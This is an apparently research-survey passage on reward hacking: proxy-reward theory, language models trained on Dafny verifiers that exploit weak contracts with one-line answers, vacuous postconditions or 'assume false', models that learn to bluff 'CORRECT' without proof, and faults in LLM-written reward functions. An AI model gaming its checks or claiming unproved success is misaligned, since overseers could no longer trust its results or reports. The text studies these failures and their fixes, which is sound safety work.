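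None of these failures required a bug in the reward code. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws deliberately, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers make such mistakes. The count also depends on how the agent is made more capable. It includes none of the Riverraid proxies, for example, but when an agent trained longer on one that penalized jerky movement too lightly, the true reward rose and then fell. The experiments predate today's large language models, but the next section describes similar omissions in language models trained against the Dafny verifier.

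### Does a hackable pair matter in practice?

One objection is that hackability is a worst-case notion. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to move from one to the other. Suppose the kitchen is worth 0.01 under the true reward and the proxy leaves it out. If policies can be random, the proxy is hackable, but no change of policy that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by as much as 0.01. In four of the nine cases above, larger networks did no worse on the true reward, although by the theorem almost any such proxy is hackable.

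The recommendation example also supports the objection. True utility falls back to its starting value of 16 when the proxy reaches 14, or 99 percent of its maximum. A system that stopped anywhere before that would have left its designers better off than at the start.

Skalse and colleagues concede much of this, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and writing that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition is symmetric, so it also counts excellent behaviour that earns a low proxy score. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would not encourage it to keep doing so. They worry more about simple behaviour that is good but has a low proxy score. An agent may find it early in training, and its designers may come to trust the proxy before further training makes the agent's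 behaviour worse.

Limiting optimization is a safeguard only if somebody knows when to stop, and the proxy return doesn't show when that is. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases they checked, including some with reward hacking. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported in detail did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

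### Approximate and probabilistic guarantees

A natural way to weaken the definition is to ignore small reversals, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most d on every step. Any policy's two returns then differ by at most d / (1 − γ), so a change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by at most

2d / (1 − γ).

For d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2 points. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can be as high as 100, so this may be acceptable. But the designer has to know that everything the proxy leaves out is worth at most 0.01 per step. If the robot can break something worth 50 points, d is 50 and the bound is too large to be useful.

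*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a guarantee of this kind for errors in the environment model. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model shifts at most 1 percent of the probability to the wrong next states, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a policy that beats another by more than 0.83 points of return in the model cannot lose to it by more than 0.83 points in reality. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 49.7 points, about half of the highest possible return. A model that is accurate enough for short-term planning may therefore be far too inaccurate for an agent that plans far ahead.

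Other guarantees limit how strongly the system optimizes the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The win rate, which is the probability that this answer beats a single new one on the proxy, is n / (n + 1), or 90 percent for n = 9. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) measures how much the proxy overrates the chosen answer on average. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, this average grows without limit as n increases. For a privacy-preserving variant of the method, it approaches a finite value, but the win rate levels off below 100 percent. The bell curve assumption is doubtful when the proxy omits a kind of harm, because an answer that does rare but serious harm of that kind produces a rare and very large error.

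In 2024 Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition of hackability that compares the agent with a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as requiring that the proxy correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and calls the proxy hackable if its best policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy cleans each of the three rooms with probability 0.5, for a true return of 1.5. The best policies under [1, 1, 0] clean at least two rooms, so this proxy is not hackable under the new definition. Under [1, 0, 0], one of the best policies cleans only the attic, for a true return of 1, so this proxy is hackable. Both proxies meet the correlation requirement, with correlations of 0.82 for [1, 1, 0] and 0.58 for [1, 0, 0].

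*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses feedback to correct a flawed proxy, and includes a theorem that rules out this kind of hacking for the repaired reward. But the definition of hacking covers only the best-scoring policy. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], a half-trained robot with cleaning probabilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 scores 1.1, compared with 1 for the reference policy, but its true return is also 1.1, compared with 1.5 for the reference policy.

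*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the agent against the worst possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. It reports better worst-case results in five environments. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so we can see which features the agent neglects. If nobody has listed the vase as a feature, it won't appear in any of those sums, including the worst-case one used in training.

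## Experiments with rewards from sound verifiers

A sound verifier accepts only what satisfies its specification. A leaky test suite or a learned judge may give a bad output a high reward by mistake. If a bad output earns a high reward from a sound verifier, the fault is outside the verifier, for instance in the specification or in the number of points each verdict earns. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained language models on rewards from sound verifiers.

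### A model trained on Dafny contracts

In the programming language Dafny, a method's specification is called its contract. The `requires` clauses (preconditions) restrict the inputs, and the `ensures` clauses (postconditions) restrict the result. A program "verifies" if Dafny's verifier can prove that it meets its contract.

For *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan of MIT trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to write Dafny programs. He used 618 programming exercises for training and held out 265 for testing. Each exercise had an English description, a Dafny contract and an empty method body. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise.

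A model can cheat such a reward by changing the task. A method whose contract is only `ensures true` verifies regardless of its result, and the statement `assume false` lets the verifier prove anything. Tan's reward code therefore compared each submitted contract with the original and searched for constructs that bypass verification, such as `assume false`. A program that failed either check received a reward of 0.

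The model was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces answers that score above the average of their group. Each group had eight answers to the same task. Training called the verifier about 200,000 times. The mean reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at the best checkpoint.

That number is a mean reward and not the share of programs that verified. If v is the share that verified and b the share that only built, then

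v + 0.1b = 0.581.

Since b is between 0 and 1 − v, v must be between 53.4 and 58.1 percent. More than half of the held-out programs therefore met their contracts, compared with at most 2.2 percent before training.

### Two contracts

Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out tasks that the software had logged throughout training. One of them, Cowbell Packing, had a contract with a single postcondition, `ensures result >= 0`. The model filled the empty method body with one line:

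```
result := 0;
```

The contract requires only that the result is not negative, so this program verifies and earns the full reward without solving the problem. The check for altered contracts found nothing because the model had not changed the contract.

In another task, Farm-area, the contract contained the answer. The task supplied a function called `RemainingFarmArea`, which computes ab − a − b + 1 for a farm that measures a by b, and the contract required the result to equal that function's value. The model's whole solution was to call it:

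```
result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
```

Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but they do different kinds of harm. The cowbell program is useless to anyone who wants to pack cowbells. The farm program returns what the formula gives, 6 for a farm of 3 by 4, so it would satisfy a user. It fails only as a training exercise, because Tan wanted the model to learn to work out algorithms, and the model instead learned to call a function that the task had supplied.

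Five tasks are enough to show that these exploits occurred, but not how common they were among the 265 held-out tasks or how much they contributed to the rise to 0.581.

### Removing the weak contracts

To get better contracts, Tan used a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how faithfully each contract matched its description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. The filter kept only 29 percent of the 677 tasks from APPS, the source of the exercises in the first experiment, compared with 58 percent of the others. This is some evidence that weak contracts were common in the first experiment, but the ratings came from a language model, and the filter also removed tasks that were merely too easy.

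Tan trained the same base model again on 919 of the remaining tasks. The mean reward on the other 230 rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The drop from 0.581 in the first experiment to 0.247 in this one doesn't show what share of the original success came from hacking, because too much else had changed. The new tasks were harder and came from more sources, and the model had to write its answers in a different format. Even before training, its reward was lower than in the first experiment. A fairer test would score both trained models on the same faithful tasks in the same format.

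The filter also made learning harder. GRPO learns from a group of answers only if their rewards differ. If each of eight answers verifies with probability p, and only verification counts, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

If each of eight answers passes independently with probability p, the chance that they include both passes and failures is 99 percent at p = 0.5 but only about 8 percent at p = 0.01. Weak contracts had given the model easy successes to learn from, and removing those contracts left more tasks on which all eight answers failed.

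The 0.1 reward for building may have added to the problem. A template that builds but proves nothing always earns 0.1. If a serious attempt verifies with probability q and otherwise doesn't build, it earns q on average, which is less than the template earns when q is below 10 percent. If failed attempts still build, a serious attempt does no worse than the template. Once all eight answers in a group earn 0.1, GRPO gets no signal to move the model away from the template. Tan observed a drift towards such templates in the first experiment. The final reward of 0.097 in the second is consistent with 97 percent of programs building and none verifying, though other mixtures would give the same figure.

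The thesis's abstract nevertheless reports this 0.097 as a verified pass rate of 9.7 percent, and compares it with 31.1 percent in a later experiment. That experiment used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and gave it up to four attempts at each task, with the verifier's error messages after each failure. Tan acknowledges that too many things changed at once to credit the error messages for the higher rate. The messages seem to have done little to help the model repair failed attempts, since 87 of 90 logged successes on held-out tasks came on the first attempt.

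### When the model writes the specification

In the thesis, the model received a contract and wrote the code, whereas in *Re:Form* it received the code and wrote the contract, along with any intermediate claims the proof needed. The first reward was for contracts that the verifier could prove. Weaker contracts are easier to prove, so this reward favours them. One model wrote the postcondition `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`. Another postcondition ended in `|| true`, where `||` means "or", so it always holds. Like the vacuous property in MOVEMO, these clauses do not constrain the program.

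The researchers' remedy, the subset reward, compares the model's contract with a reference contract that another language model had written for the same program. It pays if the verifier can prove two implications:

- reference precondition ⇒ model's precondition
- reference precondition ⇒ (model's postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

For example, a program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n, with a reference contract that requires n ≥ −1 and ensures s = n(n + 1)/2. If the model writes `ensures s >= 0`, its contract verifies but fails the second implication, because it allows s = 5 when n = 3, where the reference requires s = 6. If the model writes `requires n == 0`, which would make the proof trivial, its contract fails the first implication, because the reference also allows n = 3.

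Besides checking the two implications, the verifier must still run its ordinary check that the program meets its specification. A model could satisfy the second implication vacuously by writing `ensures false`, but no program that finishes can satisfy that postcondition.

*Re:Form* reports these results on 512 held-out programs for its smallest and largest models, with 0.5 and 14 billion parameters:

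| Model and training | Contract verifies (%) | At least as strong as reference (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B, imitation only | 33.6 | 18.0 |
| 0.5B, verification reward | 92.8 | 20.7 |
| 0.5B, with subset reward | 65.8 | 30.1 |
| 14B, imitation only | 62.9 | 34.2 |
| 14B, verification reward | 92.6 | 37.3 |
| 14B, with subset reward | 85.9 | 55.3 |

With the verification reward alone, the small model's contracts verified almost three times as often, but the share that matched the reference in strength rose by less than 3 points. Among the contracts that verified, the share at least as strong as the reference fell from 54 to 22 percent. The subset reward raised this share to 46 percent for the small model and from 54 to 64 percent for the large one. Fewer contracts verified under the subset reward, as expected when a model attempts stronger claims.

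Trivial contracts were rare after training with the subset reward. In a sample of 115 failures from the 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers counted 4 trivial contracts, 60 weak ones and 51 that the verifier couldn't prove. Some of the 60 may not have been weak, because the category includes cases where the comparison failed to parse.

One of the paper's main examples is a program that looks for a princess, marked "p", in a square grid. The reference contract assumes that there is a princess and requires the program to return her position. With the verification reward, a model wrote a contract that guarantees only that each returned coordinate is between −1 and the last index of the grid. With the subset reward, a model wrote a contract that also covers the case of no princess. It guarantees that if both coordinates are −1, no cell contains a "p", and that if neither is −1, the returned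 position contains one.

*Re:Form* describes this contract as strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, it isn't, because it allows the position (−1, 3), which the reference excludes. Neither of the contract's clauses applies to that position, since one applies only when both coordinates are −1 and the other only when neither is. The subset check should have rejected the contract, so the printed version may be incomplete.

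Even a correct subset check only compares one specification with another. If the reference leaves something out, a contract that leaves out the same thing earns the full reward.

### An audit that outranks the verifier

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in stopping models from changing the task. The model works on a program for up to 20 turns, revising it in response to the verifier's messages. Every submission goes through an integrity audit with two parts. The specification check extracts the contract from the submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly, so it catches added clauses as well as missing ones. The proof check looks for anything that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as assumptions, axioms, unfinished lemmas and instructions to skip part of the program.

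The reward also gives partial credit. To verify a program, the verifier has to prove many small claims, called proof obligations, for example that a postcondition holds on exit or that an array index stays in range. The partial score Ω (omega) is a weighted average, over the kinds of obligation, of the share proved. For code generation, postconditions have weight 1 and safety conditions such as array bounds have weight 0.5. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety conditions, and a program fails one postcondition. Then

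Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

The environment counts the obligations before the model starts, so adding trivial ones doesn't raise the score.

The score is Ω, minus 1 if the contract has changed, minus 3 if the proof check fails, plus a bonus of 2 for full verification. Ma and colleagues chose the numbers to produce this order:

| Submission | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Verifies with the original contract | 2 to 3 |
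| Partial proof with the original contract | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies after a change to the contract | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

The printed formula doesn't quite give this order. Taken literally, it awards the bonus whenever the program verifies and the proof is intact, even if the contract has changed. A program that verifies with a changed contract would then score Ω − 1 + 2, which is between 1 and 2 and higher than the score for an honest partial proof. According to the text, the audit withholds the bonus in this case, and the code presumably does so. But an engineer who proved that the reward code matched the literal formula would have verified code that rewards cheating.

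Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two benchmarks. DafnyBench contains human-written Dafny programs. SWE-Proof takes real issues from Python projects and specifies the required behaviour for Nagini, a Python verifier. The share of held-out programs that passed both the verifier and the audit rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent on DafnyBench and from 56.3 to 100 percent on SWE-Proof. A second model, trained only to write proofs and then frozen, helped with the annotations. Without it, the shares reached 88.7 and 87.5 percent.

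A comparison run on DafnyBench used the same setup but gave a reward of 1 for an acceptable verified program and 0 for anything else. It reached 71.0 percent. Since both runs had the audit, the difference shows the value of partial credit, not how much cheating the audit prevented. Partial credit lets GRPO learn from groups in which every proof fails. It also doesn't push a model to settle for the sure 0.1, because the environment keeps the model's best submission. The model can submit a partial proof and then try something riskier without losing the points.

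The audit establishes that the model answered the question it received, but not whether the question was good. The cowbell program would pass both checks and earn the verification bonus.

In a further experiment, the model had to write a patch for the real Python project as well as the verified Nagini program. The patch was graded on the project's own tests, which the model couldn't see. Before this stage of training, 76.1 percent of the Nagini programs verified and 59.6 percent of the patches passed. So for at least 16.5 percent of the issues, the model produced a verified program and a patch that failed. By the end, the best results were 88.1 percent for the programs and 72.5 percent for the patches.

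Both had improved, but the gap between them was about as wide as before. The verifier never examined the patch, only a separate program meant to capture the same behaviour, so the gap doesn't prove that the contracts were incomplete. The model was also rewarded directly for patches that passed the tests, so the rise in successful patches doesn't show that proving things helped it to fix bugs.

### Paying for an unproved claim

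A reward can also go wrong when the checker is exact and the model can't alter the question. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give an input on which the function fails, which a checker can confirm by running the function, or it can answer CORRECT, which tests can't confirm. The reward is r for BUGGY with a valid input, 0 for BUGGY with an invalid one, and b for CORRECT, whether or not the function is correct.

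On a buggy function, answering CORRECT is a bluff that always earns b. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty therefore pays better when

pr / b > 1.

One of their models found a valid input 73.5 percent of the time, so with b = 1, r would have to be above 1.36 for pr to exceed b. The same comparison applies under GRPO. If k of n answers are bluffs, a bluff's reward exceeds the group's average by an expected (n − k)/n × (b − pr). The sign doesn't depend on k, so bluffing has the higher expected reward in every mixed group if b is larger than pr.

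Most of the experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language, as a stand-in for code. Each task asks whether a goal follows from a list of facts and rules. A model can support the answer DERIVABLE with a proof, and UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. The checker can verify both. To imitate the uncheckable CORRECT, Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b for DERIVABLE without a valid proof. They measured honesty as the share of underivable goals that the model called UNDERIVABLE.

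The control was a lottery that gave reward r for UNDERIVABLE at random, with probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The average reward was the same at the start, but getting better at the task brought no extra reward.

In the easier version of the task, p was 0.77 before training. With pr/b at 0.80, both runs with the checker collapsed to at most 3 percent honest answers. At 0.95, all four runs with the checker first became less honest and then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The checker rewarded only valid lists, so the models got better at writing them, and p rose to about 0.87. That moved pr/b from 0.95 to about 1.07. The race in the title is whether p rises far enough before bluffs replace the honest attempts. In the runs that started at 0.80, p would have had to reach 0.96 to bring pr/b up to 1.

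A proof about the best-scoring policy would not have revealed this collapse. When pr/b is 0.80 and p is 0.77, r is about 4 percent larger than b. A model that always wrote a valid list would therefore score higher by being honest than by bluffing, so the best-scoring policy is honest. The trained models did not reach that policy because they started with a success rate of 0.77, and at that rate bluffing had the higher expected reward.

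Paying more for honesty helps only up to a point. On the code task, the model also saw correct functions, where CORRECT is the right answer. Updates from these functions make CORRECT more likely on buggy ones too, and updates from buggy functions make BUGGY more likely on correct ones. To a first approximation, a training step increases honesty only if

p̃r / b > 1 + κ,

where p̃ is the success rate weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both answers, and κ (kappa) measures the pull from the correct functions. κ shrinks as the model's answers on those functions settle. With pr/b at 1.25, honesty therefore first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

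With pr/b at 3, the two code models instead shifted toward answering BUGGY. Before training, they recognized 80 and 74 percent of correct functions as correct. Afterwards they recognized 45 and 52 percent, compared with 79 and 78 percent after training with a ratio of 2. A reward-maximizing policy wouldn't make this mistake, since answering BUGGY on a correct function is never rewarded.

When both answers can come with proof, the remedy is to reward only proved answers. Datalog models trained this way gave 90 to 99.5 percent honest answers throughout. Bottman and Oblomkov also tried this training as a first stage, before adding a reward for unproved claims. In the harder version of the task, three runs with this first stage ended at 78 to 82 percent honest answers, while three runs that used the second-stage rewards from the start ended at 20 to 47 percent.

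The models that collapsed hadn't lost the ability to tell derivable goals from underivable ones. Before training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish the two. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still scored a random derivable goal higher than a random underivable one 92 to 99 percent of the time, which is why the researchers call the behaviour bluffing.

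### Specification, payoffs or checker

To locate the fault in each case, one can ask which single change would have removed the failure:

| What the model did | Where the fault lay | A change that addresses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returned 0 for Cowbell Packing | Specification | A contract that defines the right answer |
| Called the function that Farm-area supplied | Specification, as a training task | A contract that doesn't contain the solution |
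| Wrote contracts that say little | Specification of a good contract | A comparison with a stronger reference |
| Wrote templates that build but prove nothing | Payoffs | No lasting advantage for a safe partial answer |
| Called buggy functions correct | Payoffs | More for a valid counterexample, or less for an unproved claim |
| Called correct functions buggy | Payoffs, through their effect on training | Less for a valid counterexample |

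The two faults need different repairs, even though the payoffs could also be called part of the specification, since somebody has to write them down. Under any payoffs that reward verification, the cowbell program would score as well as a real solution, because the verifier accepts both. The bluffing doesn't depend on the test for counterexamples, so improving that test wouldn't stop it.

Designers can get an early warning of bluffing by measuring p before training and comparing pr with b. But to find the fault in Cowbell Packing, somebody has to read the contract and know what the task was supposed to be.

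None of the failures in the table required the checker to accept something that violated its specification. The escape hatches are a borderline case. A verifier that accepts `assume false` is following the rules of its language, but its verdict no longer shows that the program meets the contract. Tan's search and the audit by Ma and colleagues close that gap. The verifiers do sometimes reject correct programs. When Dafny fails to prove a true claim, for example, a correct program goes unrewarded.

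## Checking reward functions written by language models

Language models are trained on reward functions and now also write them, mostly for simulated robots but increasingly for other language models. Engineers can test a generated reward function and prove properties of it, as they would with their own code. But they also have to check the choice of what to reward, which a human author would have made deliberately.

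### How a language model writes a reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a short task description and the parts of a robot simulator's source code that define its states and actions. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The system trained an agent on each one that ran and measured how well the agent did the task. It then gave GPT-4 the best candidate, along with the values of its separate terms at several points in training, and asked for 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds, and each task got five searches, so the system could try up to 400 reward functions per task.

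People supplied the measure of success, called the fitness function. For the 20 tasks with two robot hands, it was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Ma, Liang and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83 percent of 29 tasks. Elsewhere they say Eureka did at least as well as the experts on 24 tasks, which is also 83 percent, so the figure seems to include ties. The experts' rewards were probably not perfect either. In a survey the paper cites, 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said the results were suboptimal.

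In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a user watches videos of the agent after each round of training and describes in plain English what is wrong. GPT-4 then rewrites the reward, so the user never has to read the code. Even without this feedback, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 percent.

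Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the loop needs or extend it to new settings. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2025 system called CARD revises reward code without training a new agent in every round, and another called PROF writes rewards for agents that learn from stored data. *RLAR* (2026) applies the idea to training language models. Its agent considers up to five ways to check a task and writes the best one as a Python verifier. For tasks that need judgment, it can instead download an existing reward model.

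In *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026), the language model rewrites the reward terms with the highest uncertainty. A term's uncertainty is 1 minus its similarity to other reward code, using the greater of its similarity in wording and its similarity in meaning. A term with a similarity of 0.9 therefore has an uncertainty of 0.1 even if the code it resembles contains the same mistake, and a missing term has no score.

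### Where the faults enter

Code errors are the easiest faults to remove. Xie and colleagues reduced the error rate from 10 percent to nearly zero by running each generated program and returning any error messages to GPT-4. Eureka instead generates 16 drafts per round, so that at least one is likely to run. If each draft independently had a 50 percent chance of failing to run, all 16 would fail only about once in 65,000 rounds.

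That argument doesn't work for errors that the drafts share. If the task description doesn't mention force, all 16 drafts may leave it out, and a fitness function that measures only whether the task succeeded won't expose the omission.

A wrong formula is harder to notice because the program runs normally. Ma, Liang and colleagues show a reward function for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version seems to add the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip as a positive term, which would give the hand a higher reward for moving its fingers away. A revision replaces this with a term that falls as the distance grows.

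The revision also adds a penalty for fast spinning, but the printed formula makes the penalty smaller as the object spins faster. Above a speed limit of 0.5, the penalty is

exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)),

which is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and 0.007 at a speed of 1.5. Anyone who tried to prove that the penalty never falls as the speed rises would find this immediately. A search guided by fitness might not, because an object that spins too fast can still end up in the right orientation.

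Terms can also have the wrong weights. The statistics that Eureka returns to GPT-4 show when one term is much larger than the others or hardly changes during training, but not whether a penalty is large enough, because that also depends on later rewards.

Reward terms are often missing because the instruction left something out. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot told to open a cabinet. The instruction doesn't say whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door, and pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. In one of their experiments, a user told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down but didn't say which way up, and had to correct it after watching a video of the result.

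### A gripper with four faults

Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a reward function for a robot gripper that should pick up a wine glass and hold it in the air. The model writes:

```
def reward(distance, start, height, new_grasp):
    closeness = 1 - distance / start
    lift = -height
    bonus = 5 if new_grasp else 0
    return closeness + lift + bonus
```

The distance between gripper and glass is in metres, and `start` is its value at the beginning of the episode. The glass's height runs from 0 on the table to 1 at the target, and `new_grasp` is true whenever the gripper closes on the glass after being open. The program divides by zero if the gripper starts at the glass, and it subtracts the height when it should add it. It gives the bonus for every new grasp, so the gripper can collect it repeatedly by letting go and grasping again. It has no term for contact force, so the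 reward doesn't depend on how hard the gripper squeezes.

A static analyser finds the division by zero because the possible values of `start` include 0. Dividing by the arm's reach, say 1 metre, prevents the crash and keeps `closeness` between 0 and 1. The more obvious repair, dividing by `max(start, 0.01)`, also prevents the crash, but `closeness` is then −99 if the gripper starts at the glass and moves 1 metre away. The analyser does not flag the other faults, since each of them produces an ordinary number.

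To attempt a proof, the engineer needs a formula. Let d be the distance in metres, h the height, and g a variable that is 1 on a new grasp and 0 otherwise:

R = (1 − d) + h + 5g.

An SMT solver finds inputs where the formula and the program differ, such as d = 0, h = 1 and g = 0, where the formula gives 2 and the program gives 0. Once the engineer corrects the sign, the proof succeeds. The program still rewards repeated grasps and ignores force, because the formula does too. If the formula rewarded only the first grasp of an episode, the proof would fail until the program could record earlier grasps.

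A proof is less likely to expose a mistake in the code if the same language model wrote both the code and the formula from the same instruction. If the code leaves out force, the formula probably will too. The formula may even repeat the sign error, for example if the model treats `height` as the distance of the glass below the target. The proof would then succeed even though the code and the formula contain the same mistake.

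A fixed template prevents some faults by giving the model less to write. L2R, another system from 2023, works this way. As Ma, Liang and colleagues describe it, the language model fills in a description of the desired motion and then turns it into calls to reward functions that people wrote by hand. A template for the gripper could be

(1 − d) + w₁ × height + w₂ × (first grasp) − w₃ × max(0, force − limit),

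with the model choosing the three weights and the force limit. People need to check the template only once, and if they forbid negative weights, the model can't reverse a sign. It can still set w₃ to 0 or choose a limit that breaks the glass. The template also helps with force only because its author thought of force.

Templates restrict what the reward can express. Xie and colleagues found that their adaptation of L2R worked on only two tasks in one of their benchmarks. It represents an object by a single point, which isn't enough for an object like an office chair. In the Eureka experiments, L2R performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on tasks with many joints to control.

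A critic model is a language model that reads the instruction and the code and looks for problems. It could flag any of the four faults, and might well flag the one involving force, since its training data presumably mentions that wine glasses break. But it could also miss any of them, especially if it is the same model that wrote the code.

The closest evidence on how reliable critics are comes from programming tasks. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) built a critic that explores a task's code, runs commands and judges whether the task's tests match its instructions. Compared with human labels, the critic's best version had 76 percent precision and 87 percent recall. If "matching" is the positive label, as its name in the paper suggests, about a quarter of the tasks the critic approved had tests that didn't match their instructions. The best version also saw the reference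 solution, which nobody has for a new reward function. Even so, filtering the training tasks with the critic improved the trained model on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

### Training a gripper to see what it does

In trial training, engineers train an agent on the reward, usually in a simulator, and watch what it does. Suppose they have fixed the division and the sign, the gripper starts at the glass, lifting takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.9. A gripper that grasps the glass and then holds it up earns 6 on the first step and 2 on every later step, for a return of 24. A gripper that alternately grasps and releases the glass earns 6 on each grasp and 1 on each release, for a return of about 36.3. If training works well, the engineers will see the gripper repeatedly grasp and release the glass without lifting it. If the bonus is paid only once,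 repeated grasping returns only 15, less than the 24 from lifting.

One fault can hide another. Repeated grasping returns 36.3 whether or not the sign is wrong, because the glass stays on the table, so the video looks the same. The sign error becomes visible only after the engineers fix the bonus, when a gripper that holds the glass on the table gets 15 and one that lifts it gets 6.

The engineers may never notice that the reward lacks a force term. The reward is the same for a gentle grip and a crushing one, and training may favour a hard grip because the glass is less likely to slip. If the simulated glass can't break, the video will show the gripper holding it in the air, as requested. To catch the problem, the engineers would have to record the contact force and know how much force a real glass can withstand.

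| Check | Division by zero | Sign error | Repeatable bonus | No force term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static analysis | Finds it: `start` can be 0 | Misses it unless someone states that the reward must rise with height | Misses it: every payment is a legal value | Misses it: there is no code to examine |
| Proof against a formula | Finds it: the program must return a value for every input | Finds it if the formula has the right sign | Finds it only if the formula pays once per episode | Finds it only if the formula includes force |
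| Fixed template | Prevents it if people checked the template | Prevents it if weights can't be negative | Prevents it if the template pays once | Prevents it only with a force term, a positive weight and a safe limit |
| Critic model | Likely to find it: a common coding error | May find it by comparing the code with the task | May find it if it considers what the agent could do | May find it from general knowledge about glass |
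| Trial training | Finds it only if some episode starts at the glass | Finds it if no other fault hides it | Finds it if the agent learns to regrasp | Finds it only if someone measures force |

Two students ran a trial of this kind as their project for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford. They asked GPT-4o to write reward functions for two simulated robot-arm tasks, picking up an object and sliding one to a target. They compared a single draft with a reward function revised as in Eureka, training for up to 500,000 steps and evaluating on 100 episodes. They measured success, how well an episode's total reward correlated with success, and how often the arm's commands were too large or changed too abruptly.

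| Task and reward | Success (%) | Correlation with success | Commands too large (%) | Changes too abrupt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up, single draft | 37 | 0.88 | 34.1 | 31.8 |
| Picking up, revised | 52 | 0.96 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| Picking up, held close to a reference policy | 93 | 0.72 | 23.3 | 57.5 |
| Sliding, single draft | 14 | 0.28 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Sliding, revised | 64 | 0.87 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
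| Sliding, with safety penalties | 62 | 0.82 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Revision improved the results on both tasks, although it made the sliding motion more abrupt. The first sliding reward was the negative of the distance to the target, minus a small penalty for large commands. The students attribute its poor result to the lack of a bonus for success. But the best-scoring policy under that reward would presumably slide the object to the target anyway, so the agent may not have learned that policy.

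The policy that picked up the object 93 percent of the time moved abruptly more than twice as often as the one trained on the revised reward, but anyone choosing by success rate would have chosen it. Safety penalties made sliding smoother and barely reduced success at it, but they reduced success at picking up to 3 percent. The students treated the object as fragile but didn't measure force, so the project can't show whether any of these policies would have crushed it.

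### Auditing a checker before training

Trial training takes a lot of compute, and a fault may appear only after many steps. Three studies from 2026 looked for faults before training, by examining what a checker accepts. All concern rewards for language models, where the main danger is a false positive, a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested checkers by fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs to expose its faults. For each of three kinds of task, Ray wrote a deliberately buggy checker and a stricter one, then ran both on the same generated answers. The buggy versions accepted 83 percent of wrong arithmetic answers, 87 percent of wrong tool calls and 56 percent of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Since Ray planted the bugs and designed the answers to trigger them, these rates don't show how common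 such bugs are.

The comparison is more useful for showing which repairs matter. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the arithmetic false positives from 100 out of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers then removed none, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining 28. Ray also ran a simple search for answers that scored well with the buggy arithmetic checker. The search ended with an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15 percent of the answers.

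A low false-positive rate can mislead. When Ray tested an existing open-source validator on 80 wrong tool calls, it accepted none, but only because it failed to parse any of them. Reporting both how many inputs a checker can parse and how many it wrongly accepts guards against this.

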